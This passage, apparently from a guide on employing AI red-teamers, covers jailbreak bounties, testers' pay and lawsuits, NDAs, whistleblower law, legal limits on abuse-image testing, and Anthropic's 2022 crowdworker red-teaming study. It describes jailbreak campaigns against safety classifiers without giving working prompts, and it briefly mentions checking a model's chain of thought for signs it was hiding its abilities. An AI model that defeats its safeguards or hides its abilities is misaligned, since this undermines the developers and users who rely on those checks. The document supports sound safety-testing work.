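Anthropic's criteria for payment shaped what participants did. An automated grader compared each answer with a marking scheme and counted a question as answered if it scored at least half as well as a model without safeguards. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, for example by collecting marks through length, and left the filters largely undefeated. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores suggest. They note that participants had no reason to go beyond the halfway mark, and might have found more powerful attacks with a larger incentive. It would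 be worth paying a few people to try to cheat the grader before a bounty opens.

Anthropic then opened an improved version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. The accompanying web post, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Anthropic offered no prize money at first, but on the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four participants passed all eight on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic chose to reward all of them, paying a total of $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants, but 335 of them received nothing. The prizes may have drawn more effort, but by then participants had also had more time to learn the system.

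### A current bounty

OpenAI made its bounty for biological jailbreaks a permanent private programme in July 2026. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, and may make smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion (OpenAI, 2026). People can apply at any time by giving their name, affiliation and experience. They need an existing ChatGPT account and must sign an NDA if accepted. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes.

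OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) originally required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions without triggering moderation. The July announcement doesn't repeat the earlier requirement to be first, so an applicant should ask whether it still applies. If it does, a tester could succeed after a month's work but lose to someone who succeeded a week earlier.

Someone who could earn $90 an hour elsewhere gives up $3,600 by spending 40 hours on the $50,000 bounty. Ignoring partial awards, the expected award exceeds that only if the chance of winning is above 7.2%. Few people can expect such odds, given how long bounty hunters worked on Claude Fable 5 without success. The bounty makes more sense for someone who already has a promising attack or would enjoy the attempt anyway.

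A bounty costs the developer little if the safeguards hold, but the developer has little control over who does the work or for how long. Running one properly also takes staff time. Anthropic kept a May 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback (Anthropic, 2025).

### When payment should not depend on the result

Bounties pay people for finding flaws in a model. But an organisation that assesses a model before release has to report both good and bad findings, and OpenAI says that payment for these assessments never depends on the results.

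The rule is sound, but it can't remove every financial pressure. A small firm that gets half its income from one developer may worry about the next contract even when payment for the current one is safe. An outsider could reasonably ask how often a developer has rehired an assessor after a critical report. The developer could agree to several rounds of testing in advance, so that no single report puts later work at risk.

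Paying gig testers for their time, with a modest bonus for serious new findings, seems a sensible compromise for most campaigns. The bonus gives testers a reason to persist, and those who find nothing still earn a wage. It should be small enough that testers will share leads and won't inflate their severity ratings.

### Credits, access and recognition

API credits, which pay for use of a developer's models, are worth most to organisations that would otherwise buy the same access. A university group that needs to run 100,000 test prompts may find them useful, but a freelance tester can't pay rent with them. Credits that work only on one company's models also encourage people to study those models and neglect those of its competitors.

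Free access can attract people who have no interest in testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later round of red teaming at Anthropic. The researchers counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries blocked by the filters. The rest might have been using the bounty programme for other purposes. A developer that reports its testing effort by the number of people with access, or by all their queries, could therefore overstate it considerably.

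Some testers receive only access and publicity, and this led to a public dispute over Sora, OpenAI's video generator. On 26 November 2024, some of the several hundred artists OpenAI had given early access published a working connection to the unreleased tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They said OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red teamers and creative partners. In their open letter, quoted in Futurism's *Sora Wounds*, they objected to being "free bug testers" and said hundreds of artists were providing unpaid testing and feedback for a company worth $150 billion.

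The main reward was a competition in which OpenAI would showcase some of the films, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The artists called the compensation minimal compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. They also complained that OpenAI had to approve any video before they could share it. They did not oppose AI art, and recommended other video tools for artists to use instead.

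OpenAI rejected the accusations. In *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, Goldman (2024) reports a company spokesperson's response that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or use the tool. OpenAI said it was glad to have offered free access and would keep supporting artists through grants and events. It added that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to prioritise.

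Both sides have a point. The artists could ignore the tool for weeks, so they were not working to anyone's schedule, but OpenAI's reply shows that it benefited from their feedback, including on safeguards. Much of the trouble may have come from combining testing with promotion, since an artist who expects to criticise a product may resent being used to advertise it. A developer could offer free access to anyone who wants to experiment and pay separately for any testing it requests.

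OpenAI shut off access to the leaked tool the same day and paused early access for all the artists while it investigated. The artists made their case in a letter, not in court, so no court has ruled on it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora itself, which was using a lot of computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for developers' access.

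### Working out the effective hourly rate

An advertised rate applies only to the hours a platform counts. The effective hourly rate is total pay divided by all the hours the job took, including unpaid assessment, training and waiting. Suppose a tester works 10 paid hours at $50 an hour and spends 3 unpaid hours on a skills test and a training module. The tester earns $500 for 13 hours, or about $38 an hour, before the costs of self-employment, such as taxes, insurance, equipment and time off.

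The same calculation works for any job. Multiply the advertised rate by the share of hours that are paid.

| Unpaid share of all hours | Effective rate at $50 | Effective rate at $90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $90 |
| 10% | $45 | $81 |
| 23% (3 hours in 13) | $38 | $69 |
| 34% | $33 | $59 |
| 50% | $25 | $45 |

The higher shares are realistic for data work. John, a British worker who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, did about 36 paid hours for Outlier over three months and 12 hours of unpaid training, so a quarter of his time was unpaid. That reduces his starting rate of $15 an hour to an effective $11.25. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, with about 34% of those hours unpaid. Neither example is specifically about red teaming, and a specialist on a well-run campaign may do far less unpaid work.

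How long a project lasts matters as much as the rate. With three unpaid hours of preparation, a job with 100 paid hours at $50 still pays an effective rate of $48.54 an hour. If the platform cancels the project after two paid hours, the effective rate falls to $20. Testers can't know in advance which will happen, as Katya found at Mercor. The fairest solution is for the developer to insist that testers are paid for preparation, since the developer decides when the project ends.

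Applicants may have to work unpaid before they are hired. OpenTrain tells applicants for its general safety role to expect a skills check that may be paid or unpaid, as well as a sample report. An hour's unpaid test is reasonable for a job that will last months, but less reasonable when the platform tests 500 people for 20 places or when the sample is good enough for a client to use.

Waiting time is harder to count, because people at home can sometimes do other things while they wait. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who earned a median of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. For someone on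 the median pay and hours, eight unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective rate to just under $12 an hour. The survey comes from a union that campaigns for these workers and covers data work in general, so it is better evidence that unpaid waiting is common than of how much red-teamers lose to it.

Before accepting a job, a tester can ask whether training is paid and how pay works when tasks run out or take too long. A developer can ask its vendor the same questions and request total hours, paid and unpaid, along with the findings, because a vendor that can't supply those hours doesn't know what its testers actually earn per hour.

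### Claims over unpaid hours

Workers have taken some of these complaints to court. The main cases concern data vendors' AI training work in general, but red-teamers find jobs through some of the same companies on similar terms. The central question is whether the workers are legally employees, which would entitle them to a minimum wage and overtime.

In the most important case so far, former worker Steve McKinney sued Scale AI, which owns Outlier, in San Francisco in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that the company attracted workers with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then automatically cut or refused payment when a task went over its time limit. Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the case, also lists claims for unpaid training time and unreimbursed expenses.

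Scale AI disputed the claims. The case was heading towards trial when the two sides settled through mediation for $12.5 million, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, so no trial decided whether Scale AI had underpaid anyone. The amount suggests that the company took the claims seriously, although companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

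When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about workers' accusations of wage theft, the company replied but would not answer the specific questions. The workers estimated their hourly earnings, counting unpaid time, at about $4 for one in Portugal, less than $5 for one in the United States and $7 for one in Germany. Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, describes the work as a flexible way to earn extra income and says that tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. Both accounts could be true, because the total doesn't show how many hours people worked.

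Chloe Agape, who had worked for Scale AI as a contractor and then as an employee, filed another wage complaint against Scale AI and its contracting firm HireArt in a California court on 9 May 2025. She sought to make it a class action on behalf of other workers. According to Gazetteer SF, the US Department of Labor dropped its separate investigation into Scale AI on the same day.

A worker filed a similar proposed class action against Surge AI on 20 May 2025. The worker alleges that the company deliberately misclassified its annotators as contractors and so denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson, which also represents this worker, alleges that Surge AI required people to train and familiarise themselves with projects off the clock. Unlike the McKinney case, this one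 has no reported settlement.

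## Confidentiality, publication rights and legal protection

An outside tester usually has to sign an NDA before seeing an unreleased model. The NDA can determine whether the tester may publish a finding, reuse a technique for another client, or warn anyone outside the company about a danger. For example, OpenAI published contract excerpts containing such terms on 19 November 2025. Their wording varies enough to suggest that they come from at least two agreements with assessment organisations. An individual's contract, particularly a gig tester's, may differ from all of them.

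### What a tester must keep secret

In one version, testers must keep secret anything they learn through the work about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, suppliers, technology or research. Their own work product is also confidential, which presumably includes their prompts, notes and results. The contract's terms are confidential too, so testers can't freely compare them with colleagues' to check whether they are normal.

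Testers may use this information only for their work for OpenAI. Suppose a tester invents a new kind of jailbreak during a campaign and suspects it would also work on a competitor's model. Under this clause, the tester couldn't try it there or warn the competitor without permission, even though the competitor's users may face the same risk.

The confidentiality clause exempts information that is public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show they already had, or that they properly obtained from someone else. Because testers have to prove what they already knew, anyone who brings their own methods should make a dated record of them before the first briefing.

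Another version requires testers to keep each piece of information confidential for two years after they receive it or, if it is a trade secret, for as long as it remains one. After two years the developer will probably have replaced the model, so a warning about it would be of little use to the people who used it. The exception for trade secrets could also be wide, since a company might argue that it covers the workings of its safeguards. Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network may have to keep information confidential with no time limit. OpenAI warned in its 2023 call for applicants that projects may remain confidential "for an indefinite period".

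The version with the two-year limit also lets testers disclose information when a law or court order requires it. They must try to limit what they disclose, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court order restricting who may see the evidence), and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The exception would help a tester who receives a subpoena, but not one who decides to contact a regulator without being legally required to.

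### Permission to publish

OpenAI's assessors may use their work for research, academic publication and teaching. Under one version of the contract, the use must be non-commercial and must not reveal confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve the publication in writing first. The published clause doesn't set a deadline for OpenAI to reply or list acceptable reasons for refusing.

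OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Because the contract makes the tester's own findings confidential, the confidentiality review could remove a study's main result as well as details such as an internal code name.

Everything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model is confidential, including the model's outputs. A model counts as unreleased if it is not public on the proposed date of publication, so testers may be able to publish some findings after launch. But the definition also includes individual versions and snapshots. Testers often work on an early version that is never released, or on a helpful-only model that the developer would never release, and those results could stay confidential long after a product of the same name is released.

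A tester can partly solve this problem by repeating the work on the public version of the model. For example, a pharmacist who finds in March that an unreleased model recommends dangerous doses could ask the released model the same questions in May. Under the contract with the two-year limit, non-commercial research based on the public version is exempt from the confidentiality rules, even without OpenAI's approval. Under the stricter contract, the pharmacist would still have to submit the paper. If the developer had fixed the doses before launch, the May test would not reveal the fault, and the public might never learn about it.

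OpenAI names three reports that outside organisations published after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. Individual experts are less likely to publish under their own names. OpenAI told applicants to its network that membership wouldn't stop them from publishing their own research, and that it had published many red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts. When OpenAI publishes the findings, it chooses the wording, and readers can't tell whether the expert would have put them more strongly.

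### Contracts between vendors and gig testers

A vendor could be liable if one of its gig testers leaked something, so it has good reason to make them accept at least the restrictions it has accepted from the developer. It may add others, such as a ban on naming the vendor. A research organisation can refuse a bad clause and still have other work, but someone who earns $45 a task on a platform probably can't.

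Before signing, a gig tester should check whether the contract makes their own findings confidential, when that confidentiality ends, and whether they may talk to a lawyer, a doctor or the authorities. They should also ask whom to contact if they find something dangerous. Having a contact matters more when the vendor conceals the client's name, as Mercor did with Katya's client, because the worker can't go to the developer directly and may not know which country's regulator is responsible.

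A developer that wants its testers to have particular rights has to write them into its contract with the vendor. Otherwise it can promise openness on its website while the testers sign much stricter terms.

### How much secrecy is justified?

Some secrecy is clearly justified. If a tester immediately published a universal jailbreak for a model's biological safeguards, criminals could use it before the developer had a fix. Testers also see products before they are announced, and that information would be useful to competitors.

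NDAs also make deeper access possible, since without one a developer would probably give outsiders little more access than any customer gets. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which helped them look for signs that the model was hiding its abilities. Others tested versions with fewer safeguards.

The danger of publishing a jailbreak is a reason to delay publication and leave out the working prompt, but it is a poor reason to conceal for years that anyone found one. In ordinary computer security, researchers often give a company a fixed period to repair a flaw and then publish. A fixed period is harder to set for a model because the developer may have no complete repair, but a tester could still report the type and severity of the harm without explaining the method.

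The more serious objection is that the company under test decides what the public may read. A tester who needs its approval may soften a draft before submitting it, and nobody outside would know. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that companies can avoid bad publicity and lawsuits by limiting outside access, to the public's detriment.

Some critical findings do get published, such as SecureBio's on the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had replaced that variant by the time the report came out, so publication did it little harm. A report on a serious fault that the company had decided to leave in place would better test its willingness to allow criticism. The published reports also don't show how many drafts OpenAI rejected, or how many testers never wrote one.

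A fairer contract would give the developer perhaps 30 days to object, and only on listed grounds such as a working jailbreak or a trade secret. It would also let testers state publicly that the developer had removed something. The developer could publish a list of all its outside assessments, including those that led to no public report, so that readers could ask about them.

### Which whistleblower laws cover contractors

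Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing from retaliation, such as dismissal, and some bar companies from removing that protection by contract. Outside testers need to check whether a given law covers them or only employees.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates the developers of the most advanced models. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Early drafts also protected contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and a California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for excluding contractors, consultants and external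 auditors, the people most likely to do outside testing.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 builds on older California protections for people who report violations of the law. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, any employee can therefore report that a company has broken SB 53 or made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. Only the narrower group can report a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no rule. Transformer adds that a good lawyer could argue that the law covers certain contractors.

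That argument would probably depend on California's broad definitions of "employee" and joint employer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig mentions both in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) and advises AI developers to make sure that their contractors and service providers comply. A gig tester might have to prove that they were an employee, as the workers suing Scale AI and Surge AI have tried to do, and that the developer and the vendor jointly employed them. A court could take years to decide this, which is little help to a tester who must decide soon whether to speak.

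The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is better for contractors because it explicitly covers self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It protects only reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety or data protection, and the EU's AI Act extends the protection to breaches of that Act. However, a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken none of these laws. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so a tester needs advice on the country concerned. Testers who live outside the EU may find the directive hard to use.

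A bill in the United States would close much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former independent contractors as well as employees. They could report what they reasonably believe to be either a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at their employer with the authority to act.

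A contractor who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it reached no final decision within 180 days, sue in federal court. No contract could waive these rights or force the contractor into arbitration first. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. Back pay would be worth less to a gig tester than to an employee. Someone who lost 20 hours of work at $90 an hour would get $3,600 plus interest, although the compensation could be worth more.

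Another problem is that the bill defines an employer as whoever pays the worker in exchange for work, which for a gig tester may be only the vendor. If a developer asked the vendor to drop a troublesome tester, it isn't clear that the tester would have a claim against the developer.

The bill was still in the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Grassley argues that AI companies' NDAs discourage people from talking to the government, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

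### An example: a danger in an unreleased model

Suppose a vendor hires a virologist to test an unreleased model, on terms like those in OpenAI's excerpts. She finds that the model reliably helps with a dangerous procedure and reports the finding as serious. Three weeks later she has heard nothing, the launch date hasn't moved, and she believes the developer is ignoring her.

She may be wrong, because the developer may have fixed the fault without telling the vendor, or the vendor may not have passed on the news. So she should first ask the vendor in writing whether the developer received the report and what it decided. The vendor is the safest party for her to ask, because it arranged the work and would normally be entitled to see her findings. She should still use the official reporting channel, since an email to a friend in the vendor's sales department could breach the contract and would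 spread dangerous material. If the vendor won't help, she could ask it for a contact at the developer. Contacting the developer without permission is less risky than telling outsiders, because the developer already owns the secret, but her contract with the vendor may forbid it.

It is much less certain that she can go to a regulator. OpenAI's published clauses contain no general exception for voluntary reports to the authorities, though the full contracts may have one. California's *SB 53* lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and exempts those reports from public-records requests. But lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and so far nobody has used this model to hurt anyone. Even if she can file a report, she could still face a claim for breach of contract.

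Another US law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects people from trade-secret claims if they tell a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law. The virologist would have to suspect a violation as well as a danger. Grassley's bill, which Congress has not passed, would put her in a much stronger position because it covers ignoring a specific danger to public health. Under current law, she should talk to a lawyer before she approaches a regulator. The lawyer can advise her without seeing the model's dangerous answers.

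Telling a journalist is the riskiest choice. It would breach the confidentiality clauses, SB 53 protects only reports made to the company or the authorities, and Grassley's bill doesn't mention the press. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. The virologist would still have to show that her case fell within the directive's scope.

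Waiting for the launch wouldn't entirely free her from the NDA either. One of OpenAI's clauses exempts information that people develop independently, but only if they had no access to the confidential material. She would therefore still be bound if she found the same fault again as an ordinary user, while a scientist who had never worked on the project could publish it freely. She might be able to publish non-commercial research on the public version, but that is different from giving a journalist her original report.

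She may also want to talk to a therapist, particularly as secrecy can isolate testers from the people who would normally support them. The published clauses have no exception for therapists, and a therapist's duty of confidentiality doesn't give the tester permission to disclose. She can talk about her anxiety, her sleep and her guilt about the launch without naming the company or describing what the model produced. A developer seems unlikely to sue over a therapy session, but testers shouldn't have to guess. The developer can remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the contract that allows confidential conversations with health professionals and lawyers.

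### Safe-harbour promises

Many people test AI models without a contract. They may be academics, or hired testers who test a different company's product in their spare time. Their tests can break the terms of service, so the company might close their accounts or threaten to sue.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In March 2024, a group of 23 researchers, including Longpre and Kapoor, used a paper, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, and an open letter to ask AI companies for such a promise. They said they had experienced the effects of legal uncertainty and technical barriers themselves. They wanted legal protection for research that follows a company's vulnerability disclosure policy, and technical protection, chiefly against losing an account for doing the research.

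Researchers benefit from protection against account suspension as well as lawsuits, because a company can shut down a study without going to court. A promise not to sue doesn't help much if the company suspends an academic's account halfway through 5,000 test prompts. But a company can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher from its rules, because criminals would make the same claim. A safe harbour therefore needs conditions, such as reporting the flaw privately first and not taking other users' data. It would preferably also have someone other than the company judge disputed cases.

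A hired tester's contract usually gives permission to attack the system, much like the written authorisation that security consultants get. The permission covers only the system and methods in the contract. A tester who tries the same prompts on another company's chatbot has to rely on that company's safe harbour, if it has one.

A company can waive its own legal claims against red-teamers, but it can't promise that prosecutors or other companies won't take action. In 2022 the US Justice Department protected good-faith cybersecurity researchers, according to Newser's summary of an article by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford. Pfefferkorn wants similar protection for a kind of AI testing that no company can authorise by itself.

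### Testing for child sexual abuse images

When testers check whether a model can create sexual images of children, the output they try to get may itself be illegal, and an NDA or a developer's instructions won't make it legal. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns of legal and ethical limits on what testers can directly generate.

A recent American ruling could mislead testers. On 25 August 2026, in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled that the US Constitution protects the private possession at home of AI-generated child abuse images that depict no real child. The defendant was accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make such images. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling narrow and notes that the judge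 who wrote it invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it.

Even a gig tester who works at home shouldn't rely on this decision. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, and the lower court had let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand. Testers produce images on purpose and send the results to a vendor or developer. They also can't rule out that a model's output resembles a real child. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

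*How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Stanford researchers have urged Congress to let technology companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn repeated the call in The New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. According to her Stanford HAI page, she asked for immediate hearings on a legal safe harbour.

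In the United Kingdom, making or possessing child sexual abuse images is illegal even if they are entirely synthetic, so developers and charities haven't been able to test for them directly. Most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) points out that testers could commit an offence even by creating an image inadvertently. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson acknowledges that testers face serious legal risk.

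Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government can now create a legal defence for people it authorises to test technology. It can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make some breaches of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The defence could cover testing whether someone built or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, and whether an ordinary tool could be used to create it.

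The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't authorise anyone by itself. The government must first make regulations, which it doesn't appear to have done yet, and then approve particular testers. Until then, a developer that tells a British tester to "see if it will make one" is asking that person to risk prosecution.

Even when the scheme opens, few gig testers are likely to qualify. UK AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples. The regulations will have to specify whether an authorised company's contractors share its protection. UK AISI and the Home Office plan to consult on rules to stop material from leaking, limit what testers do, and protect their wellbeing. Such rules would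 be difficult to enforce when freelancers work on their own laptops.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate these images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence wasn't in force when the Act passed. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the UK government's factsheet on the law, says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. A tester who downloads such a model to study it would be in a different position from one who tests a mainstream chatbot, and would need authorisation once the offence takes effect.

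The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners said more still needs to be done. One limitation is that section 111 allows testing without requiring it, so a developer that does not want to know the results can still choose not to test.

Other images can be illegal to create. The UK could provide a testing defence for offences that include possessing extreme pornography and creating or requesting fake intimate images of an adult. Someone in England who tests whether an image generator will produce a fake nude of a well-known politician could therefore be breaking the law, even if the developer asked for the test and the politician never finds out.

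A developer should get legal advice for every country where its testers live, and tell the testers in writing which requests they must not make. It also needs a procedure for when a tester gets illegal output by accident. Testers normally save the exact output and send it to the developer, but copying or sending an illegal image could be a further offence. The developer should tell them beforehand to stop, make no copies, and contact a named person who has legal advice ready.

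## Briefing testers and judging what they find

A list of forbidden requests is only one part of a tester's briefing. Before writing the rest, the developer has to decide which version of the model testers will use, because the version limits what they can find.

### Which version of the model to provide

Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access.

| Version | What it can show | What it can't show |
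|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do, in time to influence the rest of its training | How safe the finished product will be |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold, and what later training has added | Whether filters outside the model will catch what it lets through |
| Nearly finished model with its filters | Whether the model and filters together stop an attack | Whether account monitoring and bans would stop the attacker |
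| Released product | Everything that a real user would face | Any fault before the public has access to it |

When safeguards block an answer, the model may still have the knowledge. If testers get an answer from a version without safeguards, the public may still be unable to get it. Testers may also underestimate an early version because it tends to be less helpful, and engineers may have to prepare that version specially for them.

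A long campaign can cover several versions of a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on that model from March to June 2024. Ten people started on early versions limited to a single exchange. Thirty then tested versions with early safeguards, and 65 tested release candidates. In the last phase, 65 people talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app. The first ten had the best chance of influencing the design, but only the last group could notice problems caused by the app.

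### The interface

The interface affects how people test. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a page resembling ChatGPT encourages testers to explore, while a page designed for labelling data steers them through set tasks and produces tidier records. An API requires more technical skill, but it lets testers count how often the same request fails.

The interface can also hide a problem completely. Someone who tested GPT-4o by reading transcripts would never have heard its voice change.

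### What a usable report contains

Besides the conversation and an explained severity rating, a few more fields would save the reader time. Suppose a housing adviser is testing a chatbot that answers tenants' questions. A good report might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version and interface | Release candidate 2, phone app |
| Conversation | Full text, including the earlier questions |
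| What went wrong | The chatbot gave the wrong deadline for replying to an eviction notice |
| How often | 4 of 10 new conversations |
| Type of harm | Incorrect legal advice |
| Severity | High |
| Reason for the rating | A tenant who believed it could lose their home without a hearing |
| Tester's confidence | Certain of the deadline in England, unsure about Scotland |

The version and the failure count let an engineer check whether the fault is still there. The last field matters because people often report on subjects they only partly understand. Without it, an engineer might mistakenly change the Scottish answer too.

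Long conversations are harder to record. A model may behave well for twelve exchanges and badly on the thirteenth, so reviewers may be unable to reproduce the failure from the bad answer alone. The same problem arises with systems that open files or use other software, because something the tester never typed may have caused the failure.

### From one finding to an automated test

OpenAI's response to GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices shows what a developer can do with a good report. The company first had to decide what kind of problem this was. Voice imitation can help criminals commit fraud, though these users weren't attempting any, and it was also unpleasant behaviour for a product. OpenAI addressed both problems by allowing the assistant to speak only in preset voices that the company had made with voice actors. This rule was convenient because a computer can check it, whereas a rule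 against "disturbing" voices would have needed a person to listen to every case.

OpenAI then trained the model on example answers in the preset voices. It also built a separate detector that compares the output voice with the approved one while the model is speaking, and cuts off the audio if they differ. To test the detector, OpenAI assembled recordings of the wrong preset voice, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and samples of human speech. It can rerun this test on any later version without recruiting anyone.

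The detector caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests. About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and about 5% in other languages, where OpenAI acknowledged ending more conversations than necessary. The underlying weakness was still in the model, so users depended on the detector. Its results on the company's own recordings also don't guarantee that it would catch every deviation with the millions of voices the company didn't collect.

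OpenAI produced many of its other voice tests by converting written prompts into synthetic speech, and warned that these tests might miss the effects of intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. A person testing the app in a noisy kitchen would cover all three without planning to, which is a reason to bring human testers back even when an automated test exists.

### Open-ended instructions: Anthropic's 2022 experiment

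A developer that is worried about a specific harm can give testers a precise task, while one that wants to discover new harms may prefer to give them few instructions. The best-documented example of the open-ended approach is Anthropic's early experiment with crowdworkers.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* how the company recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. It paid the Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. The Upwork contractors earned $20 an hour.

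Workers were asked to make an AI assistant behave badly and say offensive or harmful things. They were also asked to be creative and to stick to one subject per conversation. The instructions included a few sample topics but deliberately left "harmful" undefined. After each message, the worker saw two answers and chose the worse one. Showing two answers doubled the chance of seeing a bad one, and the workers' choices provided data for training. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

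The workers made 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic published. The workers didn't know which of 12 models they were talking to. The models came in three sizes and four types: a basic model, one with a prompt full of examples of good behaviour, one that generated 16 answers and offered only the two least harmful, and one that Anthropic had trained using human judgements.

The models trained on human judgements became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other types. The models that filtered their own answers were hardest to attack at any size, though often because they were evasive. The prompt full of good examples gave almost no protection. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had done well in earlier automated tests. They suggested that the fixed questions in those tests were less hostile than a person in conversation.

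These trends with size come from an automated harmfulness score. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size, so a developer's conclusion could have depended on which measure it used.

People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Anthropic had three reviewers rate a sample of 1,000 conversations and compared their ratings with those of the worker who had carried out the attack. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.32 on the full rating scale and 0.49 when the question was whether the attack succeeded. Leaving out the attacker's ratings raised the second figure to 0.55. People may judge their own attacks differently from how others do, which is a good reason to have somebody else check the severity ratings.

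The crowd's 38,961 attacks still left obvious gaps. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. In their own informal testing, Anthropic's staff had also found a successful type of attack that didn't appear in the crowd's data. Some workers asked about weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure these workers could tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

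### Structured instructions: the STAR study

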